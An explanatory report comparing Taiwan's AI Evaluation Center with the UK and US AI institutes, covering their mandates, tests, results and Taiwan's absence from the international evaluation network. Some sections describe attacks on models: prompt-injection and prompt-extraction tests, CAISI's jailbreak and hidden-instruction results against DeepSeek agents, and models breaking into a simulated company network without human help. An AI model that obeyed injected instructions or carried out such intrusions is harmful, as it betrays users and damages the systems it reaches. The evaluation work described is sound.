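# Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center compared with the UK and US AI institutes and their international network

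## What the three institutions were set up to do

Taiwan's AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC, also called the AI Evaluation Center), part of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, draws up tests for AI products, starting with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its closest foreign counterparts are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All three are government bodies that evaluate AI, and all date from November or December 2023. But their founding documents show that the governments were worried about different things.

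### Two kinds of evaluation

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a system a set of tasks or questions, records the output and scores it against a standard chosen in advance.

Product evaluation means testing whether an AI model or product is accurate, reliable, fair, private and secure enough for its intended use. A 2024 draft guideline from Taiwan's Administration for Digital Industries on evaluating AI products and systems, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, describes a simple fairness test. The tester asks a chatbot a question, then changes one trait in it, such as a person's sex, religion or occupation, and checks whether the answer stays the same. If the answer changes, the product may be treating people unequally.

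Frontier-risk evaluation tests whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause severe harm, for example by aiding cyberattacks or weapons development. A tester might build a mock company network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and measure how far it gets without human help, with a higher score indicating greater risk.

Both product testers and frontier-risk testers care whether an outsider can trick a chatbot into breaking its own rules. But a product test mostly needs local knowledge and ordinary access to the product, while a frontier-risk test needs people who understand hacking or pathogens and is most useful before the developer releases the model. This pre-deployment testing depends on the developer's cooperation or on a law that compels it.

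### AIEC: two committees and a plan for laboratories

AIEC came out of industrial policy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists five strands in Taiwan's AI Action Plan 2.0, a cabinet programme for 2023 to 2026: talent, technology and industry, a better operating environment, international influence, and social and humanistic questions. Setting up the centre is part of the operating-environment strand, along with promoting AI rules and standards that connect with international ones. In September 2023 the Taipei Times reported that a deputy minister planned to open the centre by the end of that year or in early 2024.

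Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs launched the centre on 6 December 2023 at National Taipei University of Technology. Meta, Microsoft and the developers of TAIDE, Taiwan's government-backed language model, attended. According to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), the centre aimed to create a trustworthy AI environment in Taiwan and help compliant Taiwanese products in foreign markets. The ministry still describes its evaluation work as a way "to grow the domestic AI industry and global market reach".

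On paper, the centre is small and closer to a pair of committees than to a laboratory. The 2024 draft guideline defines it as a committee that sets and promotes evaluation policy, plus a technical review group that helps make the test items sound and complete. The centre also maintains a website. Much of the technical work is done elsewhere. The guideline's cover names the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public research organisation, and the National Institute of Cyber Security as executing bodies.

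The plan was for a two-tier system. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the launch, said the centre would specify what to test, which would guide the development of testing tools. Separate laboratories would then use those tools and issue reports. Tang said this would begin with a government pilot alongside private laboratories. Tang's ministry drew up the test items by combining lists from the US standards agency NIST, the international standards body ISO and the EU, and adding parts of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Software could check some items automatically, while others needed expert review or input from society. Timmy Lin, presenting the centre's plans, also spoke of helping private firms set up laboratories and of expanding from language models to systems that recognise objects, classify sounds or generate images. According to the launch announcement, the first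 laboratories and verification bodies were due in 2024.

Governments commonly certify consumer goods this way, and the guideline's short reference list suggests the same approach. It lists NIST's risk framework and the EU's AI Act alongside two Taiwanese schemes, one for checking the security of mobile apps and one for labelling internet-connected devices.

### A voluntary guideline

The Administration for Digital Industries, the arm of the ministry that oversees AIEC, issued the draft guideline in March 2024. The guideline is voluntary and covers developers in the five industries under the ministry's authority: information, telecommunications, broadcasting and media, cyber security, and internet services. It does not cover banks, hospitals or carmakers.

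The draft guideline takes its four risk levels from the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when the guideline was written.

| Risk level | Examples in the guideline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, mass biometric policing | Prohibition |
| High | Critical infrastructure, hiring software, credit scoring | Testing, depending on the field of use |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfake generators | The company decides whether to test, and warns users |
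| Low | Video games, spam filters | The company manages the risk itself |

The guideline is voluntary, so it cannot ban a product, even though it uses the word "prohibition". Its test procedures cover only large language models, yet its table oddly places chatbots, the best-known use of such models, at the limited level, where the guideline itself treats testing as optional. The guideline therefore gives a chatbot developer a reason to seek a test only if the product does something more sensitive, such as screening job applicants.

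It is unclear whether the Administration ever finalised the text. The two most important documents in current Taiwanese AI policy, a 2026 law and a 2026 risk framework, neither adopt nor repeal the guideline.

### What Taiwanese law now requires

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025. The Act made the National Science and Technology Council the governing authority for AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The digital ministry therefore does not lead on AI as a whole, but Article 5 of the Act, which the Presidential Office published as *人工智慧基本法* (2026) on 14 January 2026, requires it and other agencies to "provide or recommend" tools or methods for evaluation and verification. The agencies must consult industry, scholars, civil groups and lawyers when they develop the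 tools. Sector regulators, the ministries and commissions responsible for fields such as finance or health, use the tools. They decide, in consultation with the digital ministry, which AI products count as high-risk and must carry warnings.

Article 16 makes the digital ministry responsible for a risk classification framework, which sector regulators must follow when they write their own rules. Article 19 requires government bodies to assess the risks of the AI they use. No article imposes a general duty on companies to submit products for testing, and none mentions AIEC.

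Version 1.0 of the framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2026), is dated 7 July 2026 and drops the four-level scheme. Instead, a regulator lists the AI uses in its sector, checks each against 20 types of risk, judges whether any could seriously harm interests such as national security, basic rights or life, and chooses a response. The regulator must judge severity before considering existing safeguards. For serious risks, it may require a review before a system goes into operation, including an assessment by an accredited third party. It must restrict or ban a use under its own laws if harms of the kind listed in Article 5 could occur and current technology cannot control the risk.

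Ken-Ying Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, calls the framework "a rulebook for all Taiwan government agencies", which seems right because its direct audience is officials. When the framework was still a draft, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, explained that sector regulators would keep final power over governance.

AIEC is also missing from the framework. It would be a natural supplier of the tools in Article 5, and laboratories working to its specifications could become the accredited third parties. Both roles are inferences, and the ministry could equally recommend tools made by someone else.

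Taiwan's framework also recognizes frontier risk. One of its 20 types is AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources on its own. But each regulator considers that danger within its own sector, and the framework does not assign any single body to test general-purpose models for it, which is the job Britain and the United States built their institutes around.

### The British and American institutes

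The UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government formed in 2023 to build expertise on the most capable models. In November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its remit is to test advanced models, research the risks and ways to reduce them, and inform policy.

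Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, so the renaming is better read as a statement of priorities than as a new mandate.

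The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe AI. President Donald Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, presenting the change as a break with the use of safety to justify regulation. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI. Its tasks include developing voluntary standards, conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign as well as American systems. Lutnick also gave it a role in resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

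*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes this as part of an apparent wider shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into AI, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

### Who can compel a test

None of the three institutions can force a developer to submit to a test or block a product on its own authority. In Taiwan, sector regulators hold the power to restrict AI. The UK AISI has no statutory right of access to models, so it depends on agreements with developers.

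CAISI also works by agreement with companies. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Google, xAI and Microsoft have since submitted models through CAISI too, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

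Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added to these arrangements by directing security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the model's developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing".

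On paper, CAISI has a modest role. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, among the bodies to consult on the benchmark. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has more power, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, and proposes independent research centres as assessors. The objection is fair. The order is also a marked departure from the 2025 arrangement, in which a civilian standards agency led the unclassified testing and was the industry's first point of contact.

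The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public record does not show whether CAISI will do much of the testing under the framework or very little.

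The American system may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. CAISI cannot block a model, but the administration it belongs to required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. The briefing lists this among the administration's other approaches, separate from the order's voluntary review. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with "voluntary" tests will presumably take the suspension into account. Neither AIEC nor the UK AISI has shown that it has comparable power behind it.

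Founding texts are good evidence of whether an institution can compel anyone, because it needs legal authority to do so lawfully, but they are weaker evidence of its daily work. AIEC's launch announcement named ten qualities to test, from safety to accountability, but the guideline that followed three months later had procedures for only five of them. Companies handed over models to the US institute under agreements that no statute required. AIEC's absence from the Basic Act likewise does not show how much testing it does.

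## What each institution tests and what the results show

Developers submit products to AIEC, which checks them for qualities such as privacy and fairness. Since October 2025, AIEC has also ranked language models every month on their knowledge of Taiwan. Both kinds of test differ from frontier-risk evaluation, the main work of the UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI has also scored Chinese models on politics, its one overlap with AIEC's work.

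### AIEC's product tests

The 2024 draft guideline from Taiwan's Administration for Digital Industries names ten qualities to evaluate in an AI product: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. Tang thought no counterpart abroad tested for such a broad range of risks. The guideline gives test procedures for accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness, but only defines the other five.

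A laboratory needs little more access than an ordinary business customer has. The developer provides an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions and collect its answers. The developer also discloses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, so that the laboratory tests the right configuration. The tester picks the tests, risk level and field of use in the tool, which then sends the questions and checks the replies.

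The accuracy test checks only whether a model uses words typical of Taiwan, from a list the tester compiles. Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and China often have different words for the same thing. For example, software is 軟體 in Taiwan and 軟件 in China. A model that uses the Taiwanese words could pass the test even if it gets its facts wrong.

Three tests measure reliability. In the first, the tester writes a short text around several chosen words, asks the model for the keywords and checks that they match. In the second, the model writes a text from a single word and then has to pick that word out of it. In the third, the tester adds a typing error to a short sentence, by replacing a character or changing the order of characters, and checks whether the model still translates the intended word. Current frontier models can probably pass all three easily, so these tests may no longer distinguish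 a good product from a mediocre one.

The security test covers prompt injection, in which a user types text designed to override the developer's instructions. Some inputs are meant to extract the model's hidden instructions, and others to make it break its rules. For privacy, the tester tries to elicit identity card, telephone and credit card numbers, then looks for strings of digits in the right format. This check is crude because it would flag a card number the model had made up and miss a leaked home address or medical diagnosis.

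The bias test, one of the five, checks whether irrelevant personal traits change a model's answers. For example, a tester might ask what salary an accountant with six years' experience should request, then ask again about a pregnant accountant with the same experience. If the suggested salary falls, the model has treated pregnancy as relevant to pay. The guideline lists 16 attributes to swap, including race, age, nationality, religion, politics, marriage, disability and care for relatives. Software compares the answers, with human help where necessary.

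A model may word its answer differently each time it gets the same question, so testers using this method need to run each version of a question several times to tell bias from chance. The guideline does not specify the number of runs or a pass mark. Sometimes the answer should also differ between versions. For example, a pregnant person who asks about painkillers needs different advice. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, which the guideline does not supply.

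AIEC's pilot began with TAIDE, according to Tang. A transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs records an invitation to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to join. Tang offered them a kind of pre-deployment testing, done while they prepared a release, and pointed out that AIEC needed no permission to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. But at the ministry's press conference in September 2026, the companies that described submitting models were all Taiwanese.

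Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026) describes how certification has worked since. A developer first takes a free practice test of about 1,725 public questions, then a formal test with confidential questions. ITRI runs the tests, and the National Institute of Cyber Security reviews the reports and issues certificates. The guide is unsigned and gives 2024 as the date of some results for models that came out in 2025, so its details may be unreliable. At least one product, a language model from the Taiwanese company APMIC, has passed, according to mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*.

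### The worry about Chinese training data

The monthly rankings come from a different concern. Language models learn from text, and far more Chinese-language text comes from China than from Taiwan. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2026 that much of the Chinese-language data behind ChatGPT and other mainstream models comes from web pages in China, which are written in simplified characters. Taiwan uses traditional characters. Converting the text from one script to the other is easy but does not change its content.

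In October 2023, a Taiwanese research institution withdrew a model it had adapted for traditional Chinese, apparently because the model had produced controversial answers. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's state watchdog, investigated and treated the episode as evidence of a shortage of Taiwanese training text. TAIDE, the government-backed model, had only 58 public-sector datasets available for training.

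According to *當 Fable 一夜被關掉* (iamhlb, 2026), digital minister Lin Yi-ching's examples of what can go wrong involve Taiwan's armed forces and China's, Yushan and Mount Everest, and media scrutiny and government propaganda. AIEC found that some American models gave the Chinese answer to such questions. The mountain question presumably asks for the highest peak in "our country": Yushan is Taiwan's highest, while Everest stands on China's border with Nepal. The army and mountain questions show which country the model assumes its user lives in, and only the media question is about values in the usual sense.

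The ministry's remedy is sovereign AI, which a country builds or adapts to follow its own laws, language and outlook. The ministry has been assembling a public training corpus for developers, which grew from 600 million to 6.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in its first year, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). About 3.5 billion of those tokens came from the environment ministry and cover subjects such as water quality and climate. This material is useful, but it will not do much to teach a model that "our army" means Taiwan's.

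### How AIEC scores a model's knowledge of Taiwan

AIEC gives each model three scores, for language, knowledge of society and values. The language and society scores use questions from the Chinese and social studies papers of Taiwan's university entrance exam, the General Scholastic Ability Test, from the last five years. The values score comes from the Taiwan values test, which compares a model's answers with positions on which Taiwanese society has "a certain consensus", according to the ministry's press release, reproduced by 邱 (2026) in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. The press release does not include sample values questions, the scoring rule or any model's score.

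AIEC had tested more than 130 models by 2 July 2026, according to iamhlb, and 163 by 29 July, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). The September results covered 188.

The press reports of these rounds give ranks, not scores. Max Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that APMIC had announced its results from the round published on 6 May, in which its ACE-1 model finished in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values. 吳 (2026) reported in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places in the results the ministry announced on 2 September, and that the Taiwanese model 雅婷智慧 (Yating) came fourth. Without the scores, a reader cannot tell how far Yating was behind third place.

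Fourth place out of 188 is still impressive for a company from a small country. The ranking also complicates the case for sovereign AI. If foreign training data were a serious handicap in this evaluation, American models should not have taken the top three places. The leading American developers may have largely fixed the problem, or general ability may matter so much on the two exam papers that it outweighs local knowledge. Separate scores for each model would help to settle this.

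### Do the scores measure what they should?

A published exam is a convenient test, but a model whose training data included the questions and answers can score well by recall. Such material is available online. *114學測 試題分析 社會考科* (曾, 劉 and colleagues, 2025), posted by a textbook publisher, is a full analysis of the 2025 social studies paper. *115 學年度學科能力測驗 國綜 試題分析報告* (李 and 張), posted by Taipei teachers, does the same for the 2026 Chinese paper. The dataset *taiwan exams*, on the sharing site Hugging Face, offers exam questions in machine-readable form, though the first entries it displays are from biology.

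None of this proves that a particular model memorised a particular exam. AIEC could check by comparing each model's marks on the newest exam with its marks on exams that could have been in its training data. Much lower marks on the newest exam would be a warning sign. The ministry describes its method as scientific but does not mention this problem in its September press release. The confidential questions that Meishi Journal describes would be a good defence, but they are used for product certification, while the public ranking relies on past exams.

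The 2026 Chinese exam paper is a weak tool for detecting a mainland Chinese bias. It included Taiwanese material, but according to 李 and 張 it also drew on the philosopher Han Fei, the statesmen Zhuge Liang and Cao Cao, and the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. These belong to a literary heritage that Taiwan shares with China, so a model trained mostly on text from China should handle them well. The 2024 vocabulary test comes closer to detecting such a bias. The social studies exam paper is meant to test analysis and judgement as well as knowledge, and strong general models are good at both.

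The values test avoids some of these problems but raises a harder one, which is who decides what Taiwanese people agree on. The ministry refers to "a certain consensus", but does not explain in its press release who identified it or how much agreement was enough. The ministry has used a more open method before. Under Tang, it convened an "alignment assembly", in which a small cross-section of the public deliberated about the integrity of online information, and presented the results to technology companies. A similar assembly could choose the values questions, or AIEC could cite opinion surveys for each one.

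This matters because the subject is politically sensitive. Broad support for elections or a free press is easy to document in Taiwan, but national identity and relations with China divide the main parties, and a ministry answers to whichever party governs. A test limited to values with broad support is defensible but may be easy. If the questions extend to the disputed topics, a high score could mean that a model agrees with the government. Outsiders cannot tell which topics the test covers without seeing the questions.

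The ministry has a reasonable case for testing values. Lin argues that models tend to carry the outlook of the country that trained them. If so, users already get somebody's values, and a score at least makes them visible. AIEC also scores values separately, so a company that only wants good Chinese can look at the language score. Other ministries will supply the rules and expert content for testing specialised models in fields such as finance and medicine. These tests are easier to justify than values tests, because a question about banking law usually has an official answer.

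Even a well-chosen question can give a misleading result if AIEC asks it only one way. iamhlb recommends rephrasing political questions, asking them in several languages and adding prompts that try to make the model change its answer. The same article describes Tang's experiment on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that had memorised the line that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Tang altered the model's internal processing until it discussed Taiwan as it would other disputed territories, such as Crimea. An attempt to simply reverse its stance failed, and the memorised material remained in the model. A model can therefore answer direct questions well but still revert to its earlier training under pressure.

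Meishi Journal reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on Taiwan values in an early round of 42 models, and that some Chinese models did reasonably well. The guide attributes the Chinese models' performance to distillation, or training on another model's output, but gives no evidence. It is at least as plausible that many of the questions avoided points on which Beijing and Taipei disagree.

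### Britain: can a model break into a company?

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes a frontier-risk evaluation on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. This range imitates a company's network. The institute hardened it, planted no way in, and then asked two OpenAI models to compromise it without human help.

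Both models succeeded in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, far less than a company would pay a human team for such work. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Turning off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, because testers can't tell whether a model could attack if it refuses to try. Because of the other two conditions, the result is strong evidence only that these models can find their way through a hardened but unwatched network once they have a foothold.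 It is much weaker evidence of what they could do against a company whose security staff would notice and respond. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

Success is easier to measure in this test than in AIEC's values test, because the model either takes over the network or does not, and evaluators don't first have to establish a national consensus. Realism is harder to achieve, because a simulated network can be easier or harder to take over than the real networks it represents.

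### The United States: private tests and a public verdict on DeepSeek

CAISI does much of its work out of public view. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators can work in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies concerned with AI and national security. The agreements also provide for sharing information with developers, who can then choose to improve their products.

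By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This count shows that the institute is active, but not what its evaluations found.

One of the few evaluations CAISI has published in detail covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST announced the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering performance, cost, security and censorship. Using a common technique for getting around safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than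 those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in their tasks.

CAISI also tested for political narratives and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone does not show how often either group repeated them. The White House's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, had called for evaluations of this kind, so the political test was government policy.

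The American and Taiwanese programmes overlap here but apply different standards. CAISI counted inaccurate answers that followed one foreign government's line, whereas AIEC checks whether answers agree with positions that Taiwan's ministry attributes to Taiwanese society. CAISI also used American models as its baseline, while some of AIEC's complaints are about American models. A model could do well in CAISI's comparison and still answer as if its user lived in China.

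The overlap does not extend to dangerous capabilities, for which AIEC appears to have published no tests. Neither the 2024 guideline nor the three-part evaluation of 2026 includes a test of whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon. The guideline's prompt-injection test checks only whether an outsider can misuse a product, and its definition of safety concerns malfunctions that hurt people or property.

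| Object tested | Timing | Access to the model | Harm or quality measured | Form of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIEC: products that developers submit | When the developer applies | API | Accuracy, reliability, security, privacy, bias | Certificate |
| AIEC: 188 language models by September 2026 | Monthly | Probably public APIs and open weights | Language, knowledge of society, Taiwan values | Public ranking |
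| UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Report came out after release | Safeguards off | Ability to compromise a company network | Public report |
| CAISI: models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Before and after release | Safeguards reduced or off in some cases; classified settings possible | National security capabilities and risks | Mostly private |
| CAISI: three DeepSeek models, four American ones | After release | Open weights for DeepSeek's models | Performance, cost, security, political narratives | Public report |

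## Taiwan's absence from the international network and its bilateral contacts

The UK AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Taiwan is not a member, and no public document explains why. Taiwanese officials' contacts with individual member countries have led to visits and plans, but no publicly recorded joint test of an AI model.

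### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, which promised cooperation on the science of AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes to carry it out. The Network's initial members differed from the signatories, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not get seats of their own. In September 2024, Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, confirmed Kenya as the last initial member, although it had not signed.

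The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formally launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, each represented by an AI safety institute or another government office. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and helping countries at all levels of development to take part.

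Shortly before the Network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and that it was better thought of as a gathering of bodies than as a body itself. *Safer together*, an article from the think tank The Future Society, urged the members to agree on clear membership criteria in San Francisco, but the mission statement they issued there contains none.

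### What the members do together

Members run joint tests, largely to learn how to test well. Their third exercise, discussed in Vancouver in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Australia's contribution drew on four outside organisations, including a university institute and a security company, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). Australia and Canada also led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content.

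In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego to share what they had learned about automated evaluation, in which software runs and scores the tests. The Network published the resulting list of key practices and open questions in February 2026. AIEC ranks well over a hundred models a month, so it could use such a list, which non-members can also read. But Taiwan has no say in the drafting, no place in the joint tests and no access to any results the members share privately.

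The Network changed its name between the Vancouver meeting and February 2026, dropping "AI Safety Institutes" in favour of measurement, evaluation and science. The members were already working on measurement, so the new name changed the emphasis more than the work. It also fits the American and British decisions to remove "safety" from their institutes' names. American officials now describe their participation in more national terms. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the stated aims include technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

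Both changes should make Taiwan a more natural partner, since AIEC is a measurement body and its ministry is very concerned about authoritarian influence on AI. But NIST's February 2026 announcement lists the same ten members as the list from San Francisco, and there is no public sign that anyone joined between then and early December.

### What is documented about Taiwan

Taiwan did not sign the Seoul Statement and is not on either membership list, which is the only direct evidence of its absence from the network. It is not known to have applied, or to have been invited or refused, and no Taiwanese official or member government is known to have commented on the subject.

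The record therefore establishes that Taiwan is absent from the Network, but not that it was excluded. Exclusion would mean that Taiwan had sought a place, or that members had considered offering one, and that somebody had refused. It is also possible that nobody ever raised the matter. Most countries are outside the Network, including China and the United Arab Emirates, which Adan and colleagues described as having AI development close to the frontier.

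Taiwan's government wants to take part in more international bodies of this general kind. In January 2026, its foreign and digital ministers agreed to expand participation in "international digital forums and mechanisms", according to Taiwan Today's *MOFA, MODA team up to promote integrated diplomacy* (2026). In August, the digital minister told the international department of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) to complete a "digital diplomacy" policy and action plan, according to the ministry's *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026). These aims could cover dozens of forums, so they are weak evidence of interest in the AI institutes' network.

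### Possible reasons

Taiwan's diplomatic status is the obvious possible explanation for its absence. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and none of the Network's ten members has formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. A government that treats Taiwan as a full member of an intergovernmental group can expect Beijing to protest.

A close parallel is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet the State Department lists it separately from the Pax Silica Declaration's 25 signatories, as the only "Non-Signatory Participant", according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Taiwan supports the declaration through a separate joint statement with the United States. It also attended the initiative's June 2026 summit as a non-signatory, 中央社 reported.

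The parallel supports the diplomatic explanation, but only in part. When Washington wanted Taiwan to take part, it found diplomatic wording that allowed it. Taiwan's status can therefore explain why it would not be an ordinary member of the Network, but not why it has no lesser role. Perhaps the other members would object, or perhaps Taiwan's chips matter more to Washington than its model tests.

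Other international forums have also included Taiwan. It belongs to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, whose members take part as "economies" rather than states. *參加亞太經濟合作（APEC）電信暨資訊工作小組第71次會議暨數位部長會議報告書* (黃, 葉 and 沈, 2025) records that all 21 economies, including China, attended APEC's 2025 meeting of digital ministers in Incheon. South Korea hosted that meeting and had earlier co-hosted the AI summit where the Network began. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments concerned with human rights online, invited Taiwan's digital minister to its 2024 ministerial meeting, which dealt with AI governance, according to *出席自由線上聯盟（Freedom Online Coalition, FOC）2024年部長會議暨相關會議* (黃, 葉 and colleagues, 2024).

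A related explanation is that the Network recruited its members at a summit of states, and Taiwan was not among the signatories. This explains Taiwan's absence from the initial list but not from the final one. Kenya became a member without signing, while Germany and Italy signed but were not on the final list. The membership could evidently still change after the summit, since two American cabinet members announced a different list four months later.

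The remaining issue is AIEC's mandate. The Network's founders said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI, but AIEC has published no tests of dangerous capabilities, so a member might reasonably question what it would contribute to an exercise on cyberattacks.

The Network's founding members were not all specialists in frontier risk. CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a hint that more institutes were coming, which implies that these three did not yet have one. AIEC opened in December 2023, before Japan and Singapore set up their institutes. Some members also do work much like AIEC's. *Safer together* describes a project in which Singaporean bodies and Anthropic tested models for weaknesses across languages and cultures, and the Network's mission statement recognises "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity".

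Kenya is the best test of this explanation, though an imperfect one. Its membership shows that a country could join without an established institute. Members also did not have to attend every meeting, since the Australian list of those present in Vancouver omits Kenya. However, Kenya is the only African member of a group that wants to engage every region, while East and Southeast Asia already have three members. The founders may therefore have waived a standard for Kenya that they would apply to Taiwan.

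Taiwan's diplomatic status is probably the main reason for its absence from the Network, and the way the Network happened to start probably contributed. AIEC's mandate seems the weakest of the three explanations, because the members' own mandates varied so much. These conclusions are inferred from parallel cases. A written answer from Taiwan's foreign ministry to a legislator's question would be stronger evidence.

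### Could Taiwan have a lesser role?

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed dividing the Network into tiers.

| Proposed tier | Who it is for | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some shared resources, watch decisions without voting |
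| Observer | International organisations, universities, companies, other experts and some governments | Advise and join particular projects |

Taiwan could argue for core membership on institutional grounds alone, depending on how generously one reads "equivalent". The associate tier looks more promising, because it was suggested that it might also suit countries with substantial safety work that core members hesitate to embrace for geopolitical reasons. The suggestion was made with China in mind, but it fits Taiwan rather well. However, associates are countries, so members would still have to decide what to call Taiwan.

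Observer status would let ITRI, which runs much of AIEC's testing, join a working group as a technical institution without any government taking a position on Taiwan's sovereignty. ITRI would have no vote, and some national security methods were expected to stay among governments that already share intelligence. Neither limit would matter much for a project such as testing models in different languages.

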